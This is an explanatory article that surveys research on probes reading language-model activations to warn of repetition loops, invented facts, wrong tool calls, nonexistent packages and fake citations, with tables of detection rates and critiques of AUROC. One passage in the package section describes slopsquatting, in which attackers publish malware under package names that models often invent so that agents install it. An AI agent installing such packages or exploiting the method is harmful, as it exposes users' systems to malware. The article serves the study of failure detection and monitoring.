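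Suppose a loop begins at token 1,000, and a detector flags token 700 and then 64 of the 256 tokens from 744 to 999. The loop counts toward the early-warning rate, the lead is 300 tokens, and the warning coverage is 25%. If the detector had flagged only token 700, the loop would still count and the lead would still be 300 tokens, but the coverage would be zero.

An alarm can come early by chance, so the protocol includes random alarms as a reference. Each token has the same small probability of being flagged, set to use the same alarm budget. At a probability of 0.0001 per token, for example, a healthy response of 500 tokens has a 4.9% chance of triggering an alarm. Random alarms miss most loops, and the early-warning rate for the few they catch depends only on how much text comes before the loop starts.

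### Warnings on two of the three models

The table gives early-warning rates at a 5% budget and, for the probes, the lead. "Before" means the median first alarm preceded the onset.

| Detector | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Repeated n-gram | 14% | 30% | 7% |
| seq-rep-n | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| rep/ℓ | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| Entropy | 11% | 12% | 8% |
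| Log-probability | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Linear probe | 66%, 172 before | 59%, 137 before | 26%, 108 after |
| Adapted probe, same layer | 70%, 214 before | 66%, 236 before | 31%, 76 after |
| Adapted probe, own best layer | 72%, 232 before | 58%, 182 before | 39%, 44 after |

On Apertus and Llama, the linear probe predicted most loops, far more than chance would. On Mistral, it beat random alarms by only 9 or 10 points. None of the rules based on the output did much better than random alarms, and the confidence rules did worse, because confidence rises only after the loop has started.

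On Apertus, starting the positive labels 256 tokens before the onset, rather than at the onset, raised the probe's early-warning rate from 54% to 66%. Even a probe trained only to recognise loops therefore often gives early warning, which fits the rise in score that Duan and colleagues saw with their classifier. The two studies' lead times are not comparable, because Duan and colleagues measured up to the first verbatim repetition and averaged only over early alarms, whereas De Negri and colleagues measured up to the first pass through the loop, before anything has repeated, and included late alarms in the median.

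The position of the probe's flags is better evidence that it responds to an approaching loop. On Apertus, it flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before the loop began and 6% of earlier tokens. On Llama, the figures were 9% and 3%. If the probe only detected responses that were likely to loop, the two rates should be about equal. The signal is still sparse, since the probe stayed below its threshold on most tokens even in the final stretch.

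There was no such increase on Mistral. The probe flagged 3% of the last 256 tokens and 5% of the earlier ones. This may be because Mistral's loops begin sooner, which leaves less text in which a warning could appear. Their median onset is near token 410, compared with about 820 on Apertus and 1,140 on Llama. Or Mistral's activations may contain no readable sign of a loop until it starts.

The late alarms on Mistral are still useful for stopping a loop, because the probe's median first alarm came earlier than any text rule's. If the repeating passage is longer than 108 tokens, such an alarm comes before the second copy starts.

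### Why AUROC does not find the best probe

AUROC barely reflected these differences. De Negri and colleagues trained the linear probe on Apertus at every layer from the second to the last, and its AUROC was above 0.96 at all of them, but warning coverage was seven times as high at the best layer as at the worst.

AUROC for a whole response doesn't measure how early a probe warns of a loop, because it uses only the highest score, wherever it occurs. De Negri and colleagues showed this by altering the scores of three probes, with thresholds set for a 1% budget. In one version, they erased all scores in each response except the highest, which usually lies deep inside the loop, and the early-warning rate dropped to 1% or 2%. In another, they shuffled each response's scores into a random order, which moved many high scores from the loop to the text before it, and the rate rose to 95% or 96%.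 Both versions had the same AUROC as the original, though neither could run during generation.

Choosing a probe by AUROC can therefore lead to the wrong choice. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 versions of the Apertus probe on validation data, once by AUROC and once by warning coverage, and compared each ranking with the order of warning coverage on the test data. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.33 for the AUROC ranking and 0.94 for the warning coverage ranking.

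Medicine has had the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had an AUROC of 0.87 across all its predictions, but only 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before doctors had started to test or treat for it. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

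Response length alone can produce a high AUROC for loops. Random alarms, which use no information about the text, scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on the three models. Looping responses run to the limit of 4,096 tokens, so a random alarm has many more chances to occur in them.

### What low-rank adapters add

The adapted probe is also linear, but it reads activations that training has changed to make the warning easier to find. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so there are 131,072 numbers to train, less than 1% as many. De Negri and colleagues trained such adapters together with the probe, in every layer up to the one the probe reads.

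At the same layer, the adapters raised warning coverage from 19% to 52% on Apertus, from 9% to 49% on Llama and from 3% to 15% on Mistral. The early-warning rate rose by only 4 to 7 points, because it depends only on the first alarm in each response and most of the additional flags were in responses that already had an early one.

Many of the new flags also came long before the loop. On Apertus, the share of flagged tokens more than 256 tokens before the onset rose from 6% to 35%. The adapted probe seems to detect that a response is likely to go wrong at some point, more than that a loop is about to start. This signal can still be useful, but it is a poor guide to when a system should intervene.

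On Llama, the probes may be relying partly on length to predict loops. Every probe flagged more tokens in healthy responses the longer they ran. On Apertus, the adapted probes still flagged more of the responses that would later loop than of the healthy ones at each of the first 2,048 positions, but on Llama, long healthy responses were eventually flagged as much as looping ones. Flagging more tokens as a response gets longer can help a probe because most healthy responses from these two models end before loops typically begin, so a response still running at that point is more likely to loop. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A detector that raised an alarm at a fixed token position would show how much of the warning comes from length, but the only length rule in their comparison raises its alarm at the last token.

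### The price of an early alarm

An early-warning rate is only meaningful together with the false-alarm budget, so the table shows the linear probe's rate at different budgets. The last row uses the 5% threshold on competitive programming problems and medical questions, two sources of prompts that were not in the training or validation data.

| Setting | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
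| 1% budget | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% budget | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| 10% budget | 75% | 72% | 38% |
| New sources, 5% threshold | 46% | 20% | 12% |

When false alarms were limited to 1% of healthy responses, the probe still detected between 89% and 98% of the loops, but its median first alarm came after the onset on all three models. Most of the early warning on Llama therefore depends on accepting false alarms in about 5% of healthy responses. With the limit at 10%, the text rules caught up somewhat. On Llama, seq-rep-n and rep/ℓ raised their first alarm before the onset in 52% and 53% of the loops they detected, compared with 37% for random alarms.

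A persistence rule does not remove this trade-off. De Negri and colleagues required 64 flagged tokens in a row instead of one, then lowered the threshold until the false-alarm rate was back at 5%. The adapted probe's early-warning rate fell only slightly, from 70% to 67% on Apertus and from 66% to 64% on Llama. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, the persistence rule reduced both false alarms and early alarms, much as a higher threshold might have.

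The threshold, rather than a failure to generalise, may explain much of the fall in early warnings on new sources. Only about 0.3% of healthy responses to the new prompts triggered an alarm, instead of the intended 5%, so the threshold was much too strict for them. The probe's early-warning rates on these prompts are close to its rates on familiar prompts with a 1% false-alarm budget. Recalibrating the threshold on a few hundred healthy responses of the new kind might recover many of the warnings, but De Negri and colleagues did not try this.

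The adapted probes did better on the new sources, though unevenly. On Apertus, they predicted nearly all of the loops about 630 tokens in advance, but there were only 24 loops. On Mistral, the version at its own best layer averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 41 points across three training runs that differed only in their random seed, so a single run would be very weak evidence of how well that probe works.

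The share of loops predicted also varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the linear probe warned of about two-thirds of the loops in the two main sets of mathematics problems, but only 26% of those in instruction-following tasks. Mathematics problems accounted for 228 of the 284 loops in the main test, so the overall rate of 59% mostly reflects the probe's performance on mathematics. The adapted Llama probe's results varied even more. It warned of 95% of the loops on programming problems and 2% of those on medical questions, neither of which had appeared in its training.

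## Can activations show that a model is making up facts?

Researchers can label a loop by reading the finished response, but an invented fact looks just like a true one. To train a probe for hallucinations, they therefore need labels from outside the text, such as an answer key, a source document or a web search. Any bias in those labels can end up in the probe.

Early work used short statements known to be true or false. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that classifiers on hidden states predicted a statement's truth better than the probability the model assigned to it. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) only partly confirmed this on two open models, and found the result hard to extend to text a model generated itself.

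Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024 to detect hallucinations, needs neither activations nor training labels. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model is asked when Croatia joined the European Union (in 2013) and gives the five answers "In 2013", "It joined in 2013", "The year was 2013", "2011" and "2012". If each distinct string counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 2.32 bits. Grouping by meaning puts the first three together and lowers it to 1.37 bits. If all five answers meant 2013, it would be zero. High entropy indicates uncertainty in the model's answer, but a model that answers "2011" five times also gets zero. The method also requires generating several answers to check one. Kossen and colleagues reduced the computation by training a linear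 probe to predict semantic entropy from activations, but this was less accurate.

### Labelling long answers by web search

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) presents a probe that detects invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, in long answers, where true and invented details often occur in the same sentence. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, so each of those tokens can be labeled as part of a real or invented entity, whereas a claim may not be checkable until the end of a sentence.

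Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and added about ten times as many prompts on general topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Each prompt ended with an instruction to include as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each response, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted every entity not labelled "Supported" as a hallucination.

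The researchers checked Claude's labels in two ways. A human reviewer, who also used web search, agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them (81%) but also flagged 16% of the entities they had left unchanged.

If Claude made random errors on ordinary responses at the same rates as in the Wikipedia test, even a detector that was always right would have an AUROC of at most about 0.82 against Claude's labels, whatever the share of invented entities. The probes scored higher, so either the labels are more accurate on ordinary responses or the probes have partly learned to reproduce Claude's mistakes. The second explanation is plausible because a web search is most likely to find too little about people and works that are real but obscure, and the model will have seen little about them as well.

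### Training the probe on tokens

The linear probe scores each token from its activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity gets the highest score among its tokens because sometimes only part of it is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". If the tokens in that phrase score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the phrase scores 0.9.

The training objective combines two penalties:

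loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × entity loss

The token loss compares every token's score with its label, so it penalises the probe for a low score on "born" even though that word contains no error. The entity loss compares only the highest score in the phrase with the label. ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first gets feedback on every token and later only on its highest score in each entity. In the token loss, tokens inside entities count ten times as much as the far more numerous tokens outside them.

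A second version adds low-rank adapters to the layers below the probe, as De Negri and colleagues did for loops. Here the adapters run in the model that writes the text, which avoids running those layers twice but can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this change by penalising differences between the adapted and original token probabilities. With a suitable penalty, Llama-3.1-8B kept its score on a standard knowledge test, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.890 on LongFact.

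### Accuracy on long and short answers

The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the recall at a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities. The training data did not include HealthBench (medical questions) or MATH (mathematics problems). Because mathematical solutions rarely contain entities, Obeso and colleagues gave each solution a single score, that of its highest-scoring token.

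| Detector | LongFact, long answers | HealthBench, long answers | TriviaQA, short answers | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71, 30% | 0.65, 24% | 0.84, 55% | 0.69, 32% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71, 39% | 0.60, 26% | 0.81, 55% | 0.79, 40% |
| Linear probe | 0.87, 65% | 0.87, 65% | 0.95, 86% | 0.86, 69% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90, 72% | 0.91, 71% | 0.98, 95% | 0.88, 65% |

The linear probe is clearly better than semantic entropy on long answers. Obeso and colleagues had to adapt semantic entropy for these, because the original method was designed for short answers. The probe's advantage is less consistent elsewhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain token entropy beat the probe on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy roughly matched the probe on MATH.

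Based on its recall figures, in an answer with 40 supported entities and 10 invented ones, the linear probe would flag about six of the invented entities and miss the other four. It would also flag about four of the supported entities, so about four in ten alarms would be false. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production use.

The probe's target is also narrower than factual error. For example, a sentence that credits a real scientist with someone else's discovery is wrong but contains no invented entity. The training data include some errors of this kind, because Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase, but they don't cover them systematically.

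Probes trained only on long answers worked nearly as well on TriviaQA as probes trained on TriviaQA itself, with a gap of less than 0.05 in AUROC. When probes trained on short answers were tested on long ones, the gap was about 0.10, and more training examples did not close it. Short answers would be more convenient training data because they are much easier to label. One likely reason for the difference is that each trivia response has only one labelled entity, the answer, so a probe trained on these responses never has to pick out invented details in a mostly correct long answer.

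### Do non-linear probes detect more?

A linear probe can miss a pattern that depends on how several activation values combine. Liang and Wang's *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), trained on the same kind of annotations for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

On LongFact, the AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but recall at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. On HealthBench, recall improved by about three percentage points while the AUROC fell slightly. Recall rose most on TriviaQA, from 17% to 69%. These figures are for tokens, not whole entities, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues.

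The numbers are also questionable, because the reported accuracy equals the AUROC to four decimal places for every probe on every dataset, which is very unlikely for two different measures. On an expanded version of LongFact, the network had a higher AUROC than the linear probe but found only 8% of hallucinated tokens at its normal threshold, compared with the linear probe's 58%, possibly because the network's scores were too low for that threshold. The results are therefore weak evidence that non-linear probes are worth the added complexity.

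### Reading text that another model wrote

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tests whether a detector needs the activations of the model that wrote the response. The setting is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from supplied passages, and anything in the response that the passages do not support counts as a hallucination. A separate model, the observer, processes the passages, the question and the finished response without generating any text. A probe averages the observer's activations at a middle layer over the response tokens, reduces the average to 512 numbers and applies a linear classifier.

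Probes on four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were trained on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages in the output of six models. On another 2,700 responses, the probes had AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894.

Part of this accuracy comes from differences between the six generators. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9% of its responses and Mistral-7B-Instruct in 56%, so a probe could score higher by recognising a generator's style. When Rathmayr and colleagues evaluated each generator separately, the best probe's AUROC averaged 0.857. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. Response length explained little of the accuracy, since the AUROC was still 0.881 when they compared only responses of similar length.

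Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer model directly whether the response contained anything unsupported. The AUROC of these answers ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same model. The activations held information that the model's answers did not express. Better prompts might reduce the gap, since the researchers tried only one and did not tune it.

The signal more likely comes from the observer processing the response together with the passages, which contain the evidence, than from a trace of how the generating model made its error, because the observer had no part in writing the response. Obeso and colleagues had no such passages, yet their adapted probes also worked on text from other models, typically with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on text from the model they were reading. Probes on larger models did better, and text from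 smaller models was easier to classify. This is what one would expect if the probe draws on the reading model's knowledge of the subject.

Most of the signal that these probes use therefore seems to be available to any capable model that processes the text, so a high score doesn't show that the generating model detected its own mistake. The generating model might still have additional, private information, but Rathmayr and colleagues did not compare the observers with the generators' own activations. An observer can check responses from closed commercial models, but it needs an extra pass, which took 60 to 198 milliseconds per response. The observers scored only finished responses, so the experiment did not test early detection.

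### How many tokens pass before the alarm

Obeso and colleagues' probe can run during generation, but they did not measure how quickly it detects a hallucination. A delay of a few tokens matters because hallucinated passages are often short. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found that the median hallucinated passage in RAGTruth is only six to eight tokens long.

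Snel and Oh tested how well entropy and other output measures separate hallucinated tokens from non-hallucinated ones at each position in such a passage. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token on all four models, but barely above 0.5 for later tokens. If a model makes up "Portland" as someone's birthplace, "Port" may be one of many plausible tokens, but "land" is almost inevitable after it. An entropy-based detector is therefore useful mainly at the first token, and even there the AUROC varied widely from one response to another.

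Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculated how fast any detector could react. The result uses the statistical theory behind CUSUM, the running sum that Duan and colleagues applied to loops. To make false alarms rarer, the detector has to wait for more evidence. If each hallucinated token differs strongly from healthy text, the evidence accumulates quickly. For rare false alarms, the average delay cannot be much shorter than

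delay ≥ ln γ / D

Here γ is the average number of healthy tokens between false alarms, and D is the average amount of evidence that one hallucinated token provides. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of the detector's measurements on hallucinated tokens differs from the distribution on healthy ones. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 for 33 measurements per token, which include text statistics, token probabilities and the output of a model that checks whether one text supports another. The minimum delay is then 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens, with one false alarm per 100 healthy tokens, and 2.6 tokens with one per 10,000. A different estimate of D raises the 1.3-token delay to 1.6.

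Real detectors were much slower. The table shows three of them on RAGTruth, each with one false alarm per 100 healthy tokens. The delay is an average over the hallucinations each detector caught.

| Detector | Delay | Share of hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Non-linear classifier on each token (boosted decision trees) | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
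| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token, detected hallucinations fastest but caught the fewest, so it may have been faster partly because it caught easier cases. When Itkin treated each missed hallucination as detected at the end of the response, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

Even the fastest of these alarms usually comes too late to prevent the false statement. In Itkin's data, a hallucinated token was followed by another about 91% of the time, which implies an average passage of 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens. The fastest alarm takes 11.5 tokens, by which time the typical false passage is complete. The false-alarm limit also allows more than one false alarm per healthy response on average, because responses average about 120 tokens. Limiting false alarms to 1% of healthy responses would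 require a rate about 100 times lower.

Most of the gap between the theoretical minimum and the observed delay comes from the detector compressing 33 measurements into a single score. The recurrent network's score captures only 0.78 units of evidence per token out of an estimated 3.5, which raises the expected delay to 4.6/0.78, or 5.9 tokens. Recalibrating the score does not help. Adding a measure of whether repeated samples contradict each other did not help either, although it contained new information.

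Itkin did not use activations, but he suggests they might better separate hallucinated tokens from normal ones, which would increase D and lower the minimum delay. The formula assumes the measurements look normal until the first hallucinated token. If activations change before that, a detector could raise an alarm sooner than the formula's minimum delay.

### Alarms before the false entity

The probe of Obeso and colleagues scores a token only after the model has chosen it, so it can't flag an invented entity before the model has started writing it. This is failure detection under the distinction that De Negri and colleagues draw for loops. An early warning would have to use activations from before the entity, and researchers have mostly looked for one at the end of the question.

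In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked twelve models who or what a named entity was and recorded the activations at the last token of the question. The questions covered 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, ranging from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. In all four model families, a linear probe on these activations could separate real names from invented ones, so a warning could be raised before the model starts to answer.

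A probe that reads the activations at the end of a question can estimate how likely the model is to answer wrongly, but it can't identify which answer is false or where the error will occur. Those activations are the same whatever the model answers. If a model samples ten answers and six are right, the probe gives all ten the same score. In Brzezinka's comparison, detectors that used the generated answer predicted errors better on average.

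Rathmayr and colleagues found almost no signal at the corresponding point in their task, the last token before the response. The observer's activations there predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Whether a response departs from its source evidently depends mostly on what the generator writes after that point.

In long reasoning, a detector might also give a warning partway through, before the final error. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat hallucination as a condition that develops over several steps. They judge each step and combine the judgments into a running signal for all the reasoning so far. An alarm from such a signal may come before a false conclusion but after the first faulty step, so whether it is early depends on which of the two counts as the start of the hallucination.

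### Knowledge or familiarity?

Researchers disagree about what these probes detect. Some think activations encode whether a statement is true. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) compares a model's activations when it processes a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same question, and concludes that the change in activations from question to answer contains rich information about whether the answer is true. Others think activations mainly reflect whether the model is familiar with the subject and is recalling something about it, correctly or not.

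*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates two kinds of false answer. A model that has learned little about a woman named Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may say that Obama was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. Both answers are false, but the second draws on a strong learned association, just as a correct answer does.

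They had two models complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities for the answer changed. They classed the error as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

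| What the detector uses | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Last-token activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The popularity row uses only Wikipedia page views. It detects unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the activations do, which supports the view that much of the signal is familiarity. For associated hallucinations, popularity and the answer's probability are no better than guessing. Methods that compare repeated samples also did poorly, as expected if the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

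Some of the difference comes from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They classed an error as associated only if it depended on the subject at least as strongly as the average correct answer, so these errors resemble correct answers by design. They acknowledge that this makes attention an unfair test. A strong, separate signal of truth should still have appeared in the last-token activations, but the AUROC there was only 0.69. That is above chance, so some information beyond recall may be present. The experiment covers short factual completions by two models, and the results for Mistral-7B were similar.

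A model can also recognise a name without having learned much about what it refers to. In Brzezinka's data, Qwen3-14B's activations separated real names from invented ones, but only 16% of its answers were correct even for the most popular tenth of the real names. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), an earlier study of a Polish model family, likewise reports that the models recognised entities long before they had reliable facts about them.

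Familiarity does seem to influence whether a model answers. Brzezinka identified a direction in the activations of Gemma-4-12B that corresponds to familiarity, and shifted the activations along it at one layer. Shifting them one way raised the refusal rate for well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and shifting them the other way lowered the rate for unknown entities from 73% to zero. But because Obama is well known, a refusal that depends on familiarity would not stop a model from falsely claiming that he was born in Chicago.

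A subject's popularity does not fully account for what the activations contain. In the two models where Brzezinka tested this, the familiarity score still helped predict errors after accounting for page views and entity type. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) likewise found that popularity did not explain which hallucinations stayed consistent and hard to detect. Popularity predicted them with an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

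The best evidence that probes detect more than familiarity comes from mathematics, where there is usually no named subject to recognise. Obeso and colleagues' probes distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88, although their training had focused on entities. Wang and colleagues' probe for overthinking also responded to whether an attempt was correct. However, a model can check a calculation against the steps in the text and has no such evidence for a birthplace, so these results don't show that activations reveal whether a recalled fact is true.

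A single AUROC for hallucinations can therefore hide a large difference in how well a probe detects different kinds of errors. About 16% of the Llama-3-8B errors in Cheang and colleagues' data were associated hallucinations, but the share was about 29% for the most popular subjects. Obeso and colleagues did not report the two kinds separately. Their probe may be much better at catching an invented court case than a widespread misconception about a famous person.

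## Can invented tool calls, code and citations be caught early?

An invented court case is easier to catch than a misconception about a famous person, because a program can search for the case in a database. The same is true of most other invented items, such as tools, parameters, packages and references.

The made-up item can be as small as one word. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had language models plan household tasks for a simulated robot. The prompt listed each object with the states it could take. A chair could be CLEAN, FREE, GRABBED or OCCUPIED, but a model told to arrange the chairs gave them the goal state ARRANGED. In another plan, a model gave the state INSIDE to trousers that belonged in the washing machine, though the format allows INSIDE only as a relation between two objects. On ordinary prompts in one of the two simulators, the worst model invented 5.4%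 of the states in its plans. The share rose to 15% for Gemma-2-9b when the scene contained none of the objects the task required.

### Valid form, existing names and the right choice

A tool call must have a valid form, everything it names must exist, and it must be the right call for the request. Suppose an assistant has two tools, `get_weather` and `get_news`. The first takes a city and a unit, which must be C or F. The user asks for the temperature in Oslo in Celsius.

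| Output | Error | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| `get_weather(city="Oslo", unit="C"` | missing bracket | parser |
| `get_forecast(city="Oslo", unit="C")` | no such tool | comparison with the tool list |
| `get_weather(city="Oslo", unit="C", day="today")` | no such parameter | schema validation |
| `get_weather(city="Oslo", unit="K")` | value outside the permitted set | schema validation |
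| `get_weather(city="Osloville", unit="C")` | no such city | lookup in a list of places |
| `get_weather(city="Bergen", unit="C")` | real city, but the wrong one | none of the above; possibly a probe |

A schema is a machine-readable description of a tool's parameters, their types and their permitted values. Validation checks the finished call against the schema, while constrained decoding applies the same rules as the model writes. Before each token, software sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero and rescales the rest, so the model can't name a tool that doesn't exist. For example, if the only tools are "get_weather" and "get_news", the model might still give "forecast" a probability of 0.6 after "get_", "weather" 0.3 and "news" 0.1. Removing "forecast" raises "weather" to 0.75 and "news" to 0.25.

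A drawback of this constraint is that it can turn a call that the software would have rejected into a valid call to the wrong tool, as when the user wants next week's forecast and neither tool provides it. Chakraborty and colleagues did not constrain their models, but some of the plans had this kind of error. In a scene with no washing machine, one plan turned on the shower instead. Among plans free of invented objects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly declined or returned an empty plan in 66% of the tasks that the scene made impossible, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 19%.

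Valid but wrong calls are also the more common problem. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, ran 18 open models on 750 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Llama-3.3-70B made 79 errors:

- 15 outputs had invalid syntax.
- 20 had an argument of the wrong type.
- 3 contained an invented tool or parameter name.
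- 36 had a wrong value of the right type.
- 5 were calls to a tool when none was needed.

Parsing and schema validation could catch the first 38 errors without a probe. The other 41 calls are valid and name only real tools and parameters, so looking up the names would not reveal the errors. Invented names were just as rare in most of the other models.

### What a lookup can settle

Package names are the clearest case for a lookup. A registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python, lists every package published there, so a single query shows whether a name exists. Recent models still need this check. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 3.6% to 5.0% for that year's frontier models. The model with the lowest rate gave nonexistent package names 1,098 times across 39,969 prompts, using 605 different names. Small open models do far worse. In *Evaluating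 Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 39% of the packages suggested by a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not exist. A 6.7-billion-parameter version invented 13% of its Python packages and 45% of its Rust packages.

A registry lookup no longer catches an invented package name once someone has registered it. Attackers can collect names that models often make up and publish malicious packages under them, a practice known as slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found that people had registered some of the invented names, at least one of them with malware. An agent that relies on the lookup may install such a package.

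*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 179 package suggestions from coding models as hallucinated. Half of the names did not exist on PyPI. The other half did, so a lookup would have missed them, but a classifier had found their metadata suspicious. One was `skimage`, which resembles the real package `scikit-image`. It is unclear how many of these existing packages are dangerous. To judge a name that exists, a system needs further evidence, such as the package's age and publisher, or a list of approved packages.

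*PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names during decoding, as the model writes them, rather than looking them up after the code is finished. For packages, the difference matters little as long as the check comes before installation.

Functions inside a real package are harder to check. Whether `result.sort_rows()` is valid depends on what kind of object `result` is, which may not be clear until the program runs. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can therefore catch at most 77% of library hallucinations in Python, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026). It can miss errors that depend on types it cannot infer or on which path the program takes. Running the code can expose many of the remaining errors, but only on the paths that the run takes.

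A citation lookup has to compare several fields, because a reference can combine a real title with the wrong authors. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics. They checked every field against OpenAlex, a public index of research papers, and had GPT-5.4-mini search the web in doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of 200 sampled labels. When asked for 15 references at a time, the models got every field right in only 0.4% to 8.0% of references. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave the right title in 40% of its references and the right authors in 13%. At least 32% of its references therefore had a correct title but an error in another field.

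These models had no access to a search engine, and rates for commercial products are harder to find. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4 in 2023, both long out of date, and 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools in 2025. The legal tools make errors even though they search a case-law database before they answer. One reason may be that the model can still corrupt a record while copying it, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out, so the check has to compare the final text with the record.

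*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents such a checker, CiteTracer. It splits a reference into fields, searches scholarly databases and the web, and compares each field with what it finds. It can also label a reference "potential" instead of real or hallucinated, which is useful because a paper missing from an index may still exist. The test data include 957 fabricated citations from papers rejected without full review by two conferences, one of which was the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

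### Probes on finished tool calls

A probe is most useful for the calls that pass every lookup. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small neural network as a probe for each of three models. Each probe reads the last layer's activations at the start of the tool's name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. The call is complete by then, but the software has not run it, so a wrong call can still be stopped before it does harm.

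The tasks involved calculations for finance, health and shopping. Healy and colleagues labelled a call as hallucinated if its tool name or arguments differed from a reference call, so their detector targets wrong calls in general, not only invented ones. For comparison, they ran each request three times and checked whether the calls agreed.

| Model | Wrong calls caught by the probe | False alarms | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "correct" | Wrong calls caught by repeated sampling |
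|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 53% | 3% | 86% | 76% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 18% | 73% | 57% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 24% | 74% | 83% | 45% |

On Qwen-7B, the probe was less accurate than a rule that never raised an alarm, and only about a third of its alarms were correct. Repeated sampling raised almost no false alarms on any model. Healy and colleagues report higher recall for the probe on all three models, but they average its recall over correct and wrong calls. For wrong calls alone, the probe had higher recall than repeated sampling only on Qwen-7B, though it has the advantage of needing just one run.

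The probe's figures may also be too high. Healy and colleagues set aside 20% of each model's 2,411 calls for testing, but the detailed results for gpt-oss-20B and Llama-3.1-8B cover all 2,411, which suggests those results include training data.

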